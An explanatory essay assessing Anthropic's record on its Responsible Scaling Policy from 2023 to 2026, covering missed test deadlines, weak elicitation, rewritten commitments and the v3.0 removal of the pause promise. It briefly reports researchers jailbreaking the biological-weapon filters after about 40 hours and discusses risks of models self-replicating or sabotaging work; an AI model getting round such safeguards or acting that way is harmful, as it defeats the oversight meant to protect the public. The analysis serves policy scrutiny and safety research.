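# Has Anthropic Kept Its Responsible Scaling Policy? The Record from 2023 to 2026

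## What the first policy required, and Anthropic's May 2024 account of it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy is a set of voluntary promises to test models for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, and to guard the models that have them. Anthropic has issued nine versions, up to v3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). So far as outsiders can check, it has mostly done what each version required while that version was in force, and most of the lapses it has admitted against the written text are small. The more serious complaints are about promises that Anthropic rewrote before they came due, wording that people read in different ways, and a safeguard that was not running where it should have been.

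The idea of an RSP came from the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an RSP is a developer's statement of what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which it should stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR also wanted people with a stake in the matter to be able to verify that a developer is keeping its commitments, or notice if it isn't, and it thought changes to the policy shouldn't be rushed or opaque.

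In its post on v3.0, Anthropic (2026) called the promises conditional, or "if-then", commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have a certain set of safeguards in place. Each set is an AI Safety Level (ASL), a name borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In 2023 Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for a model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

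This design is attractive because a company needn't work out every future safeguard in advance or hold back models that pose no great danger. But it depends on the tests, because a dangerous ability they miss doesn't trigger any new requirements.

### The promises an outsider could check

Version 1.0 of the policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Much of it is general, but six commitments were specific enough to check, given the right dates and figures.

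- Anthropic would test its models for next-level abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as raw computation: it is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The three-month rule was there to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and from new tools.
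- The tests were meant to go off early. Anthropic "aimed to set" a safety buffer of six times effective compute between the point where a test gives a warning and the point of real concern. That is a soft verb, and the company gave no method for showing that a particular test had such a buffer.
- Testers had to make a real effort at elicitation, that is, at drawing out the best performance a model can give. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could do the dangerous things either at once or after extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that means up to $1 million of extra work.
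- If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if the test proved too cautious, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. If the danger was close, training would stay stopped until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the line, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.
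- Anthropic would define ASL-4, including its warning tests, before it first trained an ASL-3 model.
- It would set up a policy for reporting noncompliance, with room for anonymous reports, "as part of reaching ASL-3".

An example with invented figures shows how the two testing intervals and the buffer work together. Suppose Anthropic finishes testing a model with 1 unit of effective compute on 2 January 2024. A larger model starts training and reaches 4 units on 20 February, so tests are due even though the run isn't over. If the model is only just below the warning point, a sixfold buffer puts the abilities of concern at about 24 units. The next compute test is due at 16 units. Even in this worst case, the warning comes while effective compute can still grow by half (24 divided by 16 is 1.5) as the testers work.

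If the run instead ends at 10 units on 1 April, the model never reaches 16 units, so the compute rule doesn't require tests. The three-month rule still does. Three months after 20 February is 20 May, so tests that finish on 23 May are three days late.

The sentence that sets both testing intervals begins "During model training and fine-tuning". Read literally, it would have required no test on 20 May if Anthropic had put the model on sale on 1 April and stopped training it. Anthropic also didn't say whether a test triggered by compute restarts the three months. If it doesn't, the deadline in the example was 2 April.

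A more basic difficulty with checking any of this is that most of the evidence stays inside the company. Every quarter, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, had to send a report noting any deficiencies to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders. Anthropic promised the public only that it would share evaluation results after a model's release "where possible". It did not promise to publish test dates or effective compute figures, which outsiders would need to check whether the tests were done on time.

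### Four things people call breaking the RSP

The charge that Anthropic broke its RSP can mean four quite different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The plainest way to break the policy is to miss a date or skip a step that the text requires. Anthropic (2026) admits one such case in an October 2024 entry on the web page where it logs changes to the policy. A round of tests ran three days past the three-month interval.

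The company can also act on a disputed reading, where the policy's wording has more than one meaning and the company follows one that its critics reject. Such a charge can only be settled by arguing over the text, and either side may turn out to be right. In 2024 one critic objected that Anthropic was treating v1.0's threshold for autonomous abilities as only an early warning, but withdrew the objection in October after deciding that the policy was ambiguous and had not really committed the company to more.

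Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to change a requirement before it applied. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so long as the change appeared in the document before it took effect. A change made this way didn't break the policy. Critics answer that a company hasn't committed to a pause if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it is about to apply. That is a strong objection to the value of the promise, but it isn't evidence that anyone broke it. The best-known case of a requirement changed in advance is the promise to define ASL-4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a spokesperson who was asked about it called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

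Last, the company may adopt the right safeguard, but it may not operate everywhere as described. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported a gap of this sort that lasted eleven months. Whether such a gap also misses a written requirement depends on the wording of the policy in force at the time.

### What Anthropic reported in May 2024

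Anthropic published *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) on 20 May 2024, eight months into v1.0 and just before an international AI summit in Seoul. It reports on the company's progress and lists things that had proved harder than expected.

Anthropic wrote that before release it tested frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons once they reached four times the compute of the last model tested. It said it also tested during training if a run reached that threshold, and retested its most capable model every three months. This is close to what v1.0 required, but the post uses "compute" where the policy uses "effective compute", and the policy's three-month rule covers Anthropic's models in general, not only the most capable. The post gives no test dates, so readers could not tell from it whether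 Anthropic had missed a testing deadline.

The security work had grown a good deal, with around 8% of all employees working on "security-adjacent areas". Anthropic considered a compromised employee device its greatest risk, and was introducing rules that gave staff access to model weights only for a limited time and with other people's approval. All this was preparation for ASL-3, which v1.0 did not yet require. The 8% figure measures effort rather than how hard the weights were to steal.

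The work of the Alignment Stress Testing team is the most useful item for judging compliance. Anthropic asked the team to look for faults in its evaluations and in how it was carrying out the policy. Evan Hubinger's talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* calls this a "second line of defense". Some staff run the evaluations and build the safeguards, and his team reads their reports and looks for flaws. For Claude 3 Opus, the team wrote up its thoughts on possible under-elicitation, meaning that the tests might have made the model look less able than it was. Those notes went to the board, and a summary went to the US Commerce Department. So Anthropic did have an internal check whose criticism reached people outside the team. But that criticism concerned a possible weakness, and the May 2024 account doesn't say what the team found.

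Anthropic had also "recently implemented" its channel for anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy's v1.0 didn't require this until the company reached ASL-3, and Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so the channel was in place about a year early.

In a May 2024 blog post, Anthropic conceded that the original policy was in some cases "ambiguous and needs clarification". The company had tried to fix in advance which test results would count as intolerable, so that commercial pressure couldn't loosen the standard later, and it accepted that this could produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". In the v1.0 autonomy test, for example, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold by passing half of the tasks. That rule is easy to check, but *Responsible Scaling*, a critique from the Institute for AI Policy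 and Strategy (IAPS), found the boundary difficult to translate into a level of risk to society.

Elicitation was the more serious problem. Anthropic conceded that it could not guarantee that its tests drew out all of a model's relevant abilities, since there is always another technique to try. It also said that no clear line separates trying very hard to elicit an ability from training the model to have it. The 1% rule in v1.0 was an attempt to draw one. But a tester can follow that rule and still miss a dangerous ability, in which case the company has kept its promise even though the model is more dangerous than anyone has noticed.

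In the post, Anthropic described ambiguities and methodological limits but named no requirement that it had failed to meet. It first admitted specific breaches in October.

### The questions that followed

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, shared the post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, together with the company's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus. The report used "yellow lines", which are easier tests placed ahead of the red lines at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's teams had informally estimated that three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining, would give the model a roughly 30% chance of crossing the current yellow line for autonomy, the same chance of crossing at least one for weapons, and a 5% chance for cyber. Three months was also the interval between tests, so a reader asked how high the estimate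 would have to go before Anthropic acted as though the model had already crossed.

Hatfield-Dodds thought it reasonable to carry on almost regardless of the number. He argued that the yellow lines already included a buffer, and that crossing one would mean a pause until the company had either better safeguards or a harder test that the model did not pass. He also warned against putting much confidence in the 30%. His answer is consistent with v1.0, under which a test result, not a forecast, triggers a pause. But it relies heavily on the buffer, the one commitment of the six that Anthropic had only "aimed" to meet.

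Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that scores AI companies on their safety practices, welcomed the post but asked for more detail on several points. Anthropic had written that its safeguards should be "validated publicly or by disinterested experts", and he asked whether anyone was doing that yet. Hatfield-Dodds pointed to the safety evaluations that the company already reported to the US government, and acknowledged that showing any safeguard to be sufficient is very hard. Stein-Perlman also asked for details of the reporting channel, since a company could announce one that was weak in practice. Hatfield-Dodds replied that publishing a document matters much less than whether staff see the policy as something they could actually use, which he said they did, and that reviewing internal papers for release takes time. Stein-Perlman then suggested letting an outside auditor read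 the policy and publish a verdict. Anthropic later published the text. Another reader asked where a worried employee could turn outside the company, and Hatfield-Dodds thought that was more a question for governments.

That same spring, Stein-Perlman had sent the large AI companies a list of questions, which he published as *Questions for labs* (2024). He asked Anthropic whether METR or any other independent group had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities before its release, and exactly when the RSP triggered evaluations. He was disappointed that the policy, which used the words "During model training and fine-tuning", seemed to require no tests once a model was in use.

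Hatfield-Dodds told him that this was "a simple drafting error" and that Anthropic meant the three-month commitment to continue during deployment, had corrected the wording for the next version, and had been "acting accordingly all along". That settled what the company intended for deployment, but after the May post Stein-Perlman was still asking whether the commitment also applied during a training run if three months passed before compute had risen fourfold.

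Hatfield-Dodds had spoken of a forthcoming v1.1, but Anthropic never issued one, and the faulty sentence stayed in force until v2.0 replaced it in October 2024. Until then, the public had only an employee's word that the tests had continued after release. The account is believable because the stated purpose of the three-month rule was to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which continue after a model's release.

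## October 2024: the first admitted shortfalls and the outside critics

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced v1.0 of the policy with v2.0 and published its first review of how well it had followed the old version. Its page of RSP updates lists four ways it fell short of "the full letter" of the requirements, and judges that all of them posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. Anthropic chose, described and graded these cases itself, so the list shows what it was prepared to admit, and it may have missed other lapses.

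### The four shortfalls

Anthropic finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. It said its teams had used the time to refine their elicitation, which made the tests better, and it called the policy's definition of the interval ambiguous. One commenter on LessWrong read the old rule as measuring the interval from the end of one round to the end of the next, which is hard to schedule if nobody knows in advance how long a round will take.

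The three-day delay can't have mattered much. In a footnote to v2.0, Anthropic very informally estimated that improvements made after initial training, which the three-month rule was meant to catch, multiply effective compute by 3 per year. At that rate, a model's effective compute grows about 32% in three months and a further 1% in three days. Progress is uneven, and a new technique could arrive in those three days, but it could as easily arrive the day after a test.

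Anthropic had also changed its autonomy tests. An appendix to v1.0 listed five tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, and described them as examples and placeholders that would "almost certainly change substantially". In the latest round the testers used other tasks, and Anthropic didn't update the policy to match, although on one reading v1.0 required it to. The company believes that the new tasks measured the same standard better, which may well be true. But outsiders can't tell whether the new tasks were easier without seeing how one model scored on both sets, and Anthropic's entry gives no scores.

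The admission about elicitation is more serious. Anthropic conceded that testers had left basic methods out of some of its evaluations, and it named two, best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting. Best-of-N means letting the model answer a question several times and keeping the best answer, while chain-of-thought prompting has the model work through the problem in steps before it answers. Both are well known and cost little to run, so testers should assume that attackers would use them.

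Elicitation techniques can make a large difference to a test's results. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gets a difficult step in making a weapon right once in ten attempts. A tester who allows one attempt per question records a success rate of 10%. An attacker who can recognise a right answer and lets the model try ten times will get one about 65% of the time. A test with weak elicitation may miss such an ability entirely, while a test run three days late would still find it, three days later.

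Anthropic said that its internal report on the model's capabilities disclosed these gaps, that the company was now tracking them systematically, and that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic's blog post accompanying v2.0, makes the problem sound even smaller, saying that the company might have gotten "slightly better model performance" with standard techniques.

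Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, did not believe this. He pointed to Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus from earlier that year, in which the testers said they expected they had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". They had used a poor method of stopping the model from refusing dangerous requests, and they thought their prompting was probably far from optimal, especially in the weapons tests. Even so, he thought better elicitation was unlikely to have taken a model across a threshold in the latest round.

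Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the new policy, replied with what he called a more precise version. He wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This defence is more believable than the one on Anthropic's updates page, which says that the tests probably did not miss much. Hubinger accepts that they missed a good deal and relies instead on the models' distance below the thresholds. But the testers had measured that distance with the same weak tests, so it is reassuring only if someone has a fair idea of how far better elicitation could raise the scores.

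The remaining admission concerns the safety buffer, which was supposed to help with this problem. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the tests were "not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". The company said it had no technique for predicting a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities currently improve fairly smoothly as models grow, but conceded it might need proper quantitative predictions later.

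Since v1.0 had only "aimed" at a sixfold buffer, Anthropic could have argued that this was not a shortfall, and it deserves some credit for listing it. But the admission weakens the claim of minimal risk, because nobody had measured a margin in that domain that could cover whatever the elicitation had missed. It is not public whether the tests with weak elicitation were in the same domain.

Anyone can see that the three-day delay posed minimal risk, and the changed tasks probably did too. On elicitation and the buffer, readers have to trust the people who had seen the scores. Those people were probably right, since even a persistent critic agreed with them about the thresholds, but nobody outside could check.

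### How v2.0 changed the rules that Anthropic had missed

In v2.0, Anthropic rewrote every rule on its list of shortfalls.

| | v1.0 (September 2023) | v2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time between full rounds of tests | Three months | Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements |
| Elicitation | Extra work costing up to 1% of the model's training cost | Enough work to match what a realistic attacker could do |
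| Safety buffer | Sixfold in effective compute, as an aim | No figure; informal forecasts of how the model will do in the next round |
| Autonomy tests | Five placeholder tasks | No fixed tests; Anthropic must make a case that the model is far enough from the threshold |

Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog at the end of v2.0. It says that the three-month interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods, that specific techniques go out of date as research advances, and that the science of evaluations was too immature for anyone to say confidently how large a buffer should be. On this account, the company tried untested rules, found that several worked badly, and replaced them openly. A less favorable account is that it failed to follow its own rules during the first year, then relaxed them on the same day it admitted the lapses, without needing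 outside approval.

Both accounts are partly right, depending on the rule. Doubling the interval between rounds to six months loosened the policy, when a three-day overrun might have justified only a few days' grace or a rule about when a round must begin. By Anthropic's own rough estimate of a threefold gain per year, improvements after training could now add about 73% in effective compute between rounds, up from 32%. Still, Anthropic had a decent reason. Weak elicitation was the most worrying problem in the review, and if teams were rushing, running fewer but better tests is a sensible trade. Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the time being, but not once models come closer to being dangerous and progress speeds up.

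The new elicitation rule is arguably stricter than the old one, though it no longer includes a number that an auditor could look up. Testers must now use versions of a model without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and must at least fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. This addresses one of the faults in the Claude 3 Opus tests.

The loss of the buffer is harder to defend. A fourfold rise in effective compute remained the other trigger for a full round of tests, so a model could still grow a great deal between rounds, and v2.0 has no fixed margin to cover that growth. If a model is just below a threshold, a footnote allows the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training to less than a fourfold increase, but doesn't require it. The sixfold buffer wasn't giving much protection either, because nobody could measure it. Removing it made the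 policy reflect more accurately what the testers knew, but also removed a commitment that Anthropic could have broken.

Anthropic fixed one old problem by removing the sentence that seemed to exempt models already in use. The new tests explicitly cover existing models as well as new ones. But the new interval soon caused a dispute. Under v2.0, Anthropic will "routinely" make a quick preliminary check and start a full round of tests if six months' worth of improvements have built up. Stein-Perlman objected that this sets no firm limit. If Anthropic makes its quick checks every two months, one might fall after five and a half months and the next after seven and a half, and only then would the full round begin. The policy adds that a full round should "ideally" finish within about a month. Hubinger read the text as a promise of a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman agreed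 that this was surely the intention, but wanted Anthropic to say so plainly.

A footnote in v2.0 commits Anthropic to follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive where the policy is "unintentionally ambiguous". Anthropic will then aim to clarify the wording in the next version. It had blamed ambiguous wording for two of its four shortfalls. From October 2024 on, it could comply in such cases by following its own officer's reading, which makes a breach that depends on a disputed reading very difficult to prove.

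Under v1.0, a test score past a set mark was supposed to start a fixed procedure. Under v2.0, Anthropic must argue that a model is safely below a threshold, and if it can't, it must treat the model as having crossed it. Putting the burden of proof on the company is an improvement, because tests chosen in advance might never reveal a dangerous ability. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company has met that burden. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a deployment, but v2.0 does not require approval from either.

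In return, Anthropic promised to periodically release information about internal reports of noncompliance. This went further than v1.0's promise to share evaluation results where possible.

### The claim about the autonomy threshold

Stein-Perlman thought the admission about placeholder tasks misdescribed a worse problem, which he had raised himself. In the main text of v1.0, a model counted as ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks in the appendix. But in the Claude 3 Opus report, Anthropic called a 50% score on five such tasks a yellow line, meaning an early warning. He thought Anthropic had turned a binding threshold into a warning without amending the policy. He objected that the company had implied it wouldn't need to respond as the policy required if a model reached the threshold, though he did not claim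 that any had.

Hubinger answered that this was a matter of terminology. People inside Anthropic often used "yellow line" for the score past which they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, which is also when stronger safeguards should begin. Another reader then worked through the text and largely agreed with Hubinger. The appendix offered its five tasks only as examples, so this reader took the threshold to be a 50% success rate on tasks of that general kind, with the five as one way to test for it. On that reading, Anthropic had never changed the threshold. Stein-Perlman withdrew the charge on 15 October, apologised, and kept the mistaken criticism in a footnote to his post for reference.

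The same reader did find that the test had too few tasks to give a reliable warning. With only five tasks, a model has to pass three to reach the 50% threshold. A model that would pass 60% of all such tasks is over that threshold, but if the five are a random sample, it will pass two or fewer about 32% of the time and not trigger the warning. A warning threshold should be easier to reach than the threshold it protects. However, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, which may have made the test more cautious than these figures suggest.

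So Anthropic had not broken the policy here, though it had written a central rule so loosely that a careful reader misunderstood it. Version 2.0 soon made the dispute moot by turning the old threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to further tests and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer believed that these abilities, at the level first set, called for ASL-3. This weakened the requirement, but Anthropic made the change openly, while it still classed all its models as needing only ASL-2 safeguards.

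### The missing security list

In v1.0, Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its "implemented ASL-3 security measures" once RAND, an American research organisation, had published a report on protecting model weights from theft. RAND published the report in late May 2024. In the discussion under his October post, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic had never published the list.

He was right about the months when v1.0 was in force. But on the day v2.0 replaced it, Anthropic published descriptions of 17 kinds of security control it planned for ASL-3. These included requiring other employees to approve temporary access to model weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping its offices for surveillance equipment. Stein-Perlman welcomed this and tentatively thought the planned safeguards looked good.

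The descriptions aren't quite what Anthropic had promised. They are "non-binding" and concern plans, and although the company says that many of the measures were already in place, it doesn't say which. In its defence, it could hardly have listed a complete set of implemented ASL-3 measures before it had finished implementing them, and v1.0 set no deadline beyond the publication of RAND's report. But it could have published a partial list in June, or said in October that it had dropped the promise. This lapse is at least as clear as the one over the placeholder tasks, and Anthropic should have included it in its list of admitted shortfalls.

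### SaferAI's lower rating

At the start of October, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, ranked Anthropic first among six companies. TIME reported that Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5, or "moderate". After v2.0 came out, SaferAI lowered the rating.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that Anthropic had moved from precise definitions to vague descriptions, and was in effect asking the public to "trust us". His main example was that Anthropic had replaced a 50% score on autonomy tasks with a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

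His comparison is a little unfair, since the two thresholds concern different abilities and the checkpoint still included tasks of two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman agreed that the policy had become vaguer and that the new threshold was much higher, but he doubted that the old one had ever been as precise as Papadatos suggested. He saw little change in the weapons threshold and did not think the ASL-3 security standard had weakened. Another commenter found that standard more specific in one important respect, because Anthropic now named the attackers it had to keep out, such as criminal hackers and corporate spies, and those it did not have to keep out, such as state programmes that specifically target the company.

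Papadatos was criticising the policy's text, and the rating behind his criticism drew on public documents, not an inspection of the company, so none of this is evidence that Anthropic broke its policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI's Stelling, Murray and colleagues take each company's written commitments at face value, and warn that they may overrate a company that promises a lot and follows through poorly. They gave Anthropic's v2.2 a score of 34%, the highest of twelve companies. They had changed their method since 2024, so the two scores don't show whether the policy had improved.

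Stein-Perlman proposed strong third-party auditing to address the vagueness. Version 2.0 includes an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed the main procedures. Hatfield-Dodds said he knew of no organisation that could currently carry out a fuller audit. Someone from METR agreed that METR was short of staff, but said the bigger obstacle was whether companies would share access and information. METR could, for instance, go through a checklist of good testing practice with a company, or place an employee inside it to watch how the tests were done.

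## March 2025 to February 2026: commitments changed before they applied

In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed rules that it had already failed to meet. Over the next sixteen months it changed three commitments before they applied: a promise to define ASL-4, part of the ASL-3 security standard, and finally the promise to pause. Between these changes, the ASL-3 safeguards became required, and the company put them in place.

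### The promise to define ASL-4

The first of these was the promise in v1.0 to define ASL-4, including its warning tests, before training an ASL-3 model. The order matters because a company that already has a powerful model has more to lose by setting the next threshold low.

Anthropic announced the end of this promise in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March. It said that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels, so a rule about the next level up added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. This moved the deadline for describing the ASL-4 safeguards from the first ASL-3 model to the first model that needs ASL-4.

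Fifty-two days later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The same day, the news site Obsolete published *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, which accused the company of treating a model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. Anthropic then pointed out to the site that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this reply and clarified that the main version history didn't explicitly flag the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it.

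Anthropic was right about the thresholds. Two of the policy's thresholds called for ASL-4 protection. A model would reach the first if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme, and the second if it could speed up AI development enough to produce two years' worth of progress in one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it announced that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 safeguards on the model.

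But Obsolete was right that v1.0 had promised more. The new policy had no detailed warning tests for ASL-4, and Anthropic wrote only that it planned to add more information about the safeguards later. In February 2026, Anthropic itself described ASL-4 and beyond as "largely undefined".

It is less clear when Anthropic removed the promise from the policy. Its spokesperson pointed Obsolete to the October 2024 revision, but the change log entry for that revision doesn't mention the promise, and Anthropic first gave notice of its removal in March 2025. The date matters because a model released in late May was probably in training before 31 March. If the promise was still in force then, it may have applied before Anthropic withdrew it. In the company's defence, since October 2024 an ASL had meant a set of safeguards rather than a class of model, so it was hard to say what "an ASL-3 model" was.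 Of the three cases, this one gives the weakest support for saying that Anthropic changed the rule in time, though it isn't a clear breach.

### A narrower security standard

Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. Version 2.1 of the policy required controls that would "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May, requires controls only against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people with no access to the systems that process model weights. It classes anyone who has that access, or can request it for a limited time, as a "sophisticated" insider, and no longer requires protection against them. The label "sophisticated" is misleading because it depends on a person's permissions,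 not their skill.

Anthropic explained in the change log that the weapons scenarios ASL-3 was meant for involve large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model. It said they are more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For the other ASL-3 threshold, AI that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

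The argument about weapons is flawed because a single employee who put the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards. The argument then depends on very few employees being able to do this, which is a reasonable claim, but the change log contains no estimate of the risk.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea of RSPs and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had been confused about what ASL-3 security was for. Some believed it should prevent even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard that didn't cover sophisticated insiders. He thought Anthropic probably met that standard even without its main new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its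 systems. In version 2.2, Anthropic adopted the lower standard.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), complained that the company's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient", and a change made eight days before a release fits that description. The change took effect before the standard first applied, so Anthropic didn't break the policy. But under the old wording, outsiders could have asked in late May whether the controls dealt with "most" insider risk, and the answer isn't publicly known.

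### The safeguards that did come into force

The activation of ASL-3 is the best evidence that the policy could make Anthropic do something burdensome. Company scientists could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help a novice build a biological weapon, though they had not established that it could. Since v2.0 required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 safeguards unless it could rule out that risk, the company activated them, calling the step "precautionary and provisional".

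Anthropic added blocking classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons. It also improved jailbreak detection, offered a bounty for finding jailbreaks, and tightened security for the model weights. According to Karnofsky, the classifiers took a lot of work. Staff had to build them into the company's products, keep running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure that partners selling Claude on other platforms ran them too. He believed Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the RSP, though he was unsure it was worth the effort. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

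Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the protection was very effective, and in a comment under Karnofsky's post he estimated that jailbreaking any model took roughly ten hours. Others pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had explicitly left out of the scope of these protections. One of the researchers behind that example said that they had later bypassed the biological filters too, after about 40 person-hours of work, and that Anthropic had fixed the weakness after they reported it. This doesn't show a breach, because version 2.2 required that attackers be highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently and that the company fix weaknesses quickly, not that it stop every jailbreak. A more serious problem, which came to light in 2026, was that the classifiers had not been running on some contractor traffic.

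### Version 3.0 drops the promise to pause

In v2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The detailed rules for stopping covered only ASL-3, so beyond that level readers had to rely on this general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

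The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security against well-resourced attackers, including states, is now a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" it alone. The company will grade itself on the goals in a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, but these are "not hard commitments". Anthropic still promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

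| Situation | v2.2 (May 2025) | v3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks the safeguards that a model needs | Use equivalent interim measures or withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable ones | No general promise to delay |
| A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | No general promise to delay; the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if this argument plays a major role |
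| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | No special rule | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models can show that they contain the risk | No special rule | Delay until Anthropic matches them |

No particular release depended on this change. But Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years they would reach abilities likely to cross the ASL-4 thresholds. He saw no plausible way to have the expected safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years.

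Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It added that its tests often can't show whether a model is dangerous, so it would struggle to persuade anyone else to stop. It also cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security, SL5, isn't currently possible. That example slightly overstates Anthropic's case, since Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, the level below, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026).

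Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, also noticed a smaller loss. Under v2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks from the model's own goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 contains neither the threshold nor the commitment.

Anthropic didn't weaken its existing safeguards, and it kept the anonymous reporting channel, the yearly outside review of procedures and the ban on agreements that stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns. It also took on new duties, mainly to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering its public models and any internally deployed ones that pose significant extra risk.

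### Can a lawful change break a promise?

Karnofsky took significant responsibility for v3.0 and defended it by arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always said so in writing. He also argued that the old rules were doing harm. Declaring that a model had crossed an ASL-4 threshold would have forced the company to stop or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short, though he didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable call. He also thought that people achieve more with goals they can reach than with goals they can't, as a runner does better trying for a personal record than a world record.

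His remark about pressure matters for judging compliance before 2026, because Anthropic assessed its own models and the person leading its work on the policy says there was strong pressure to reach one answer. Removing the penalty is one way to address this, and having outsiders make the judgement is another. But v3.0 requires outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

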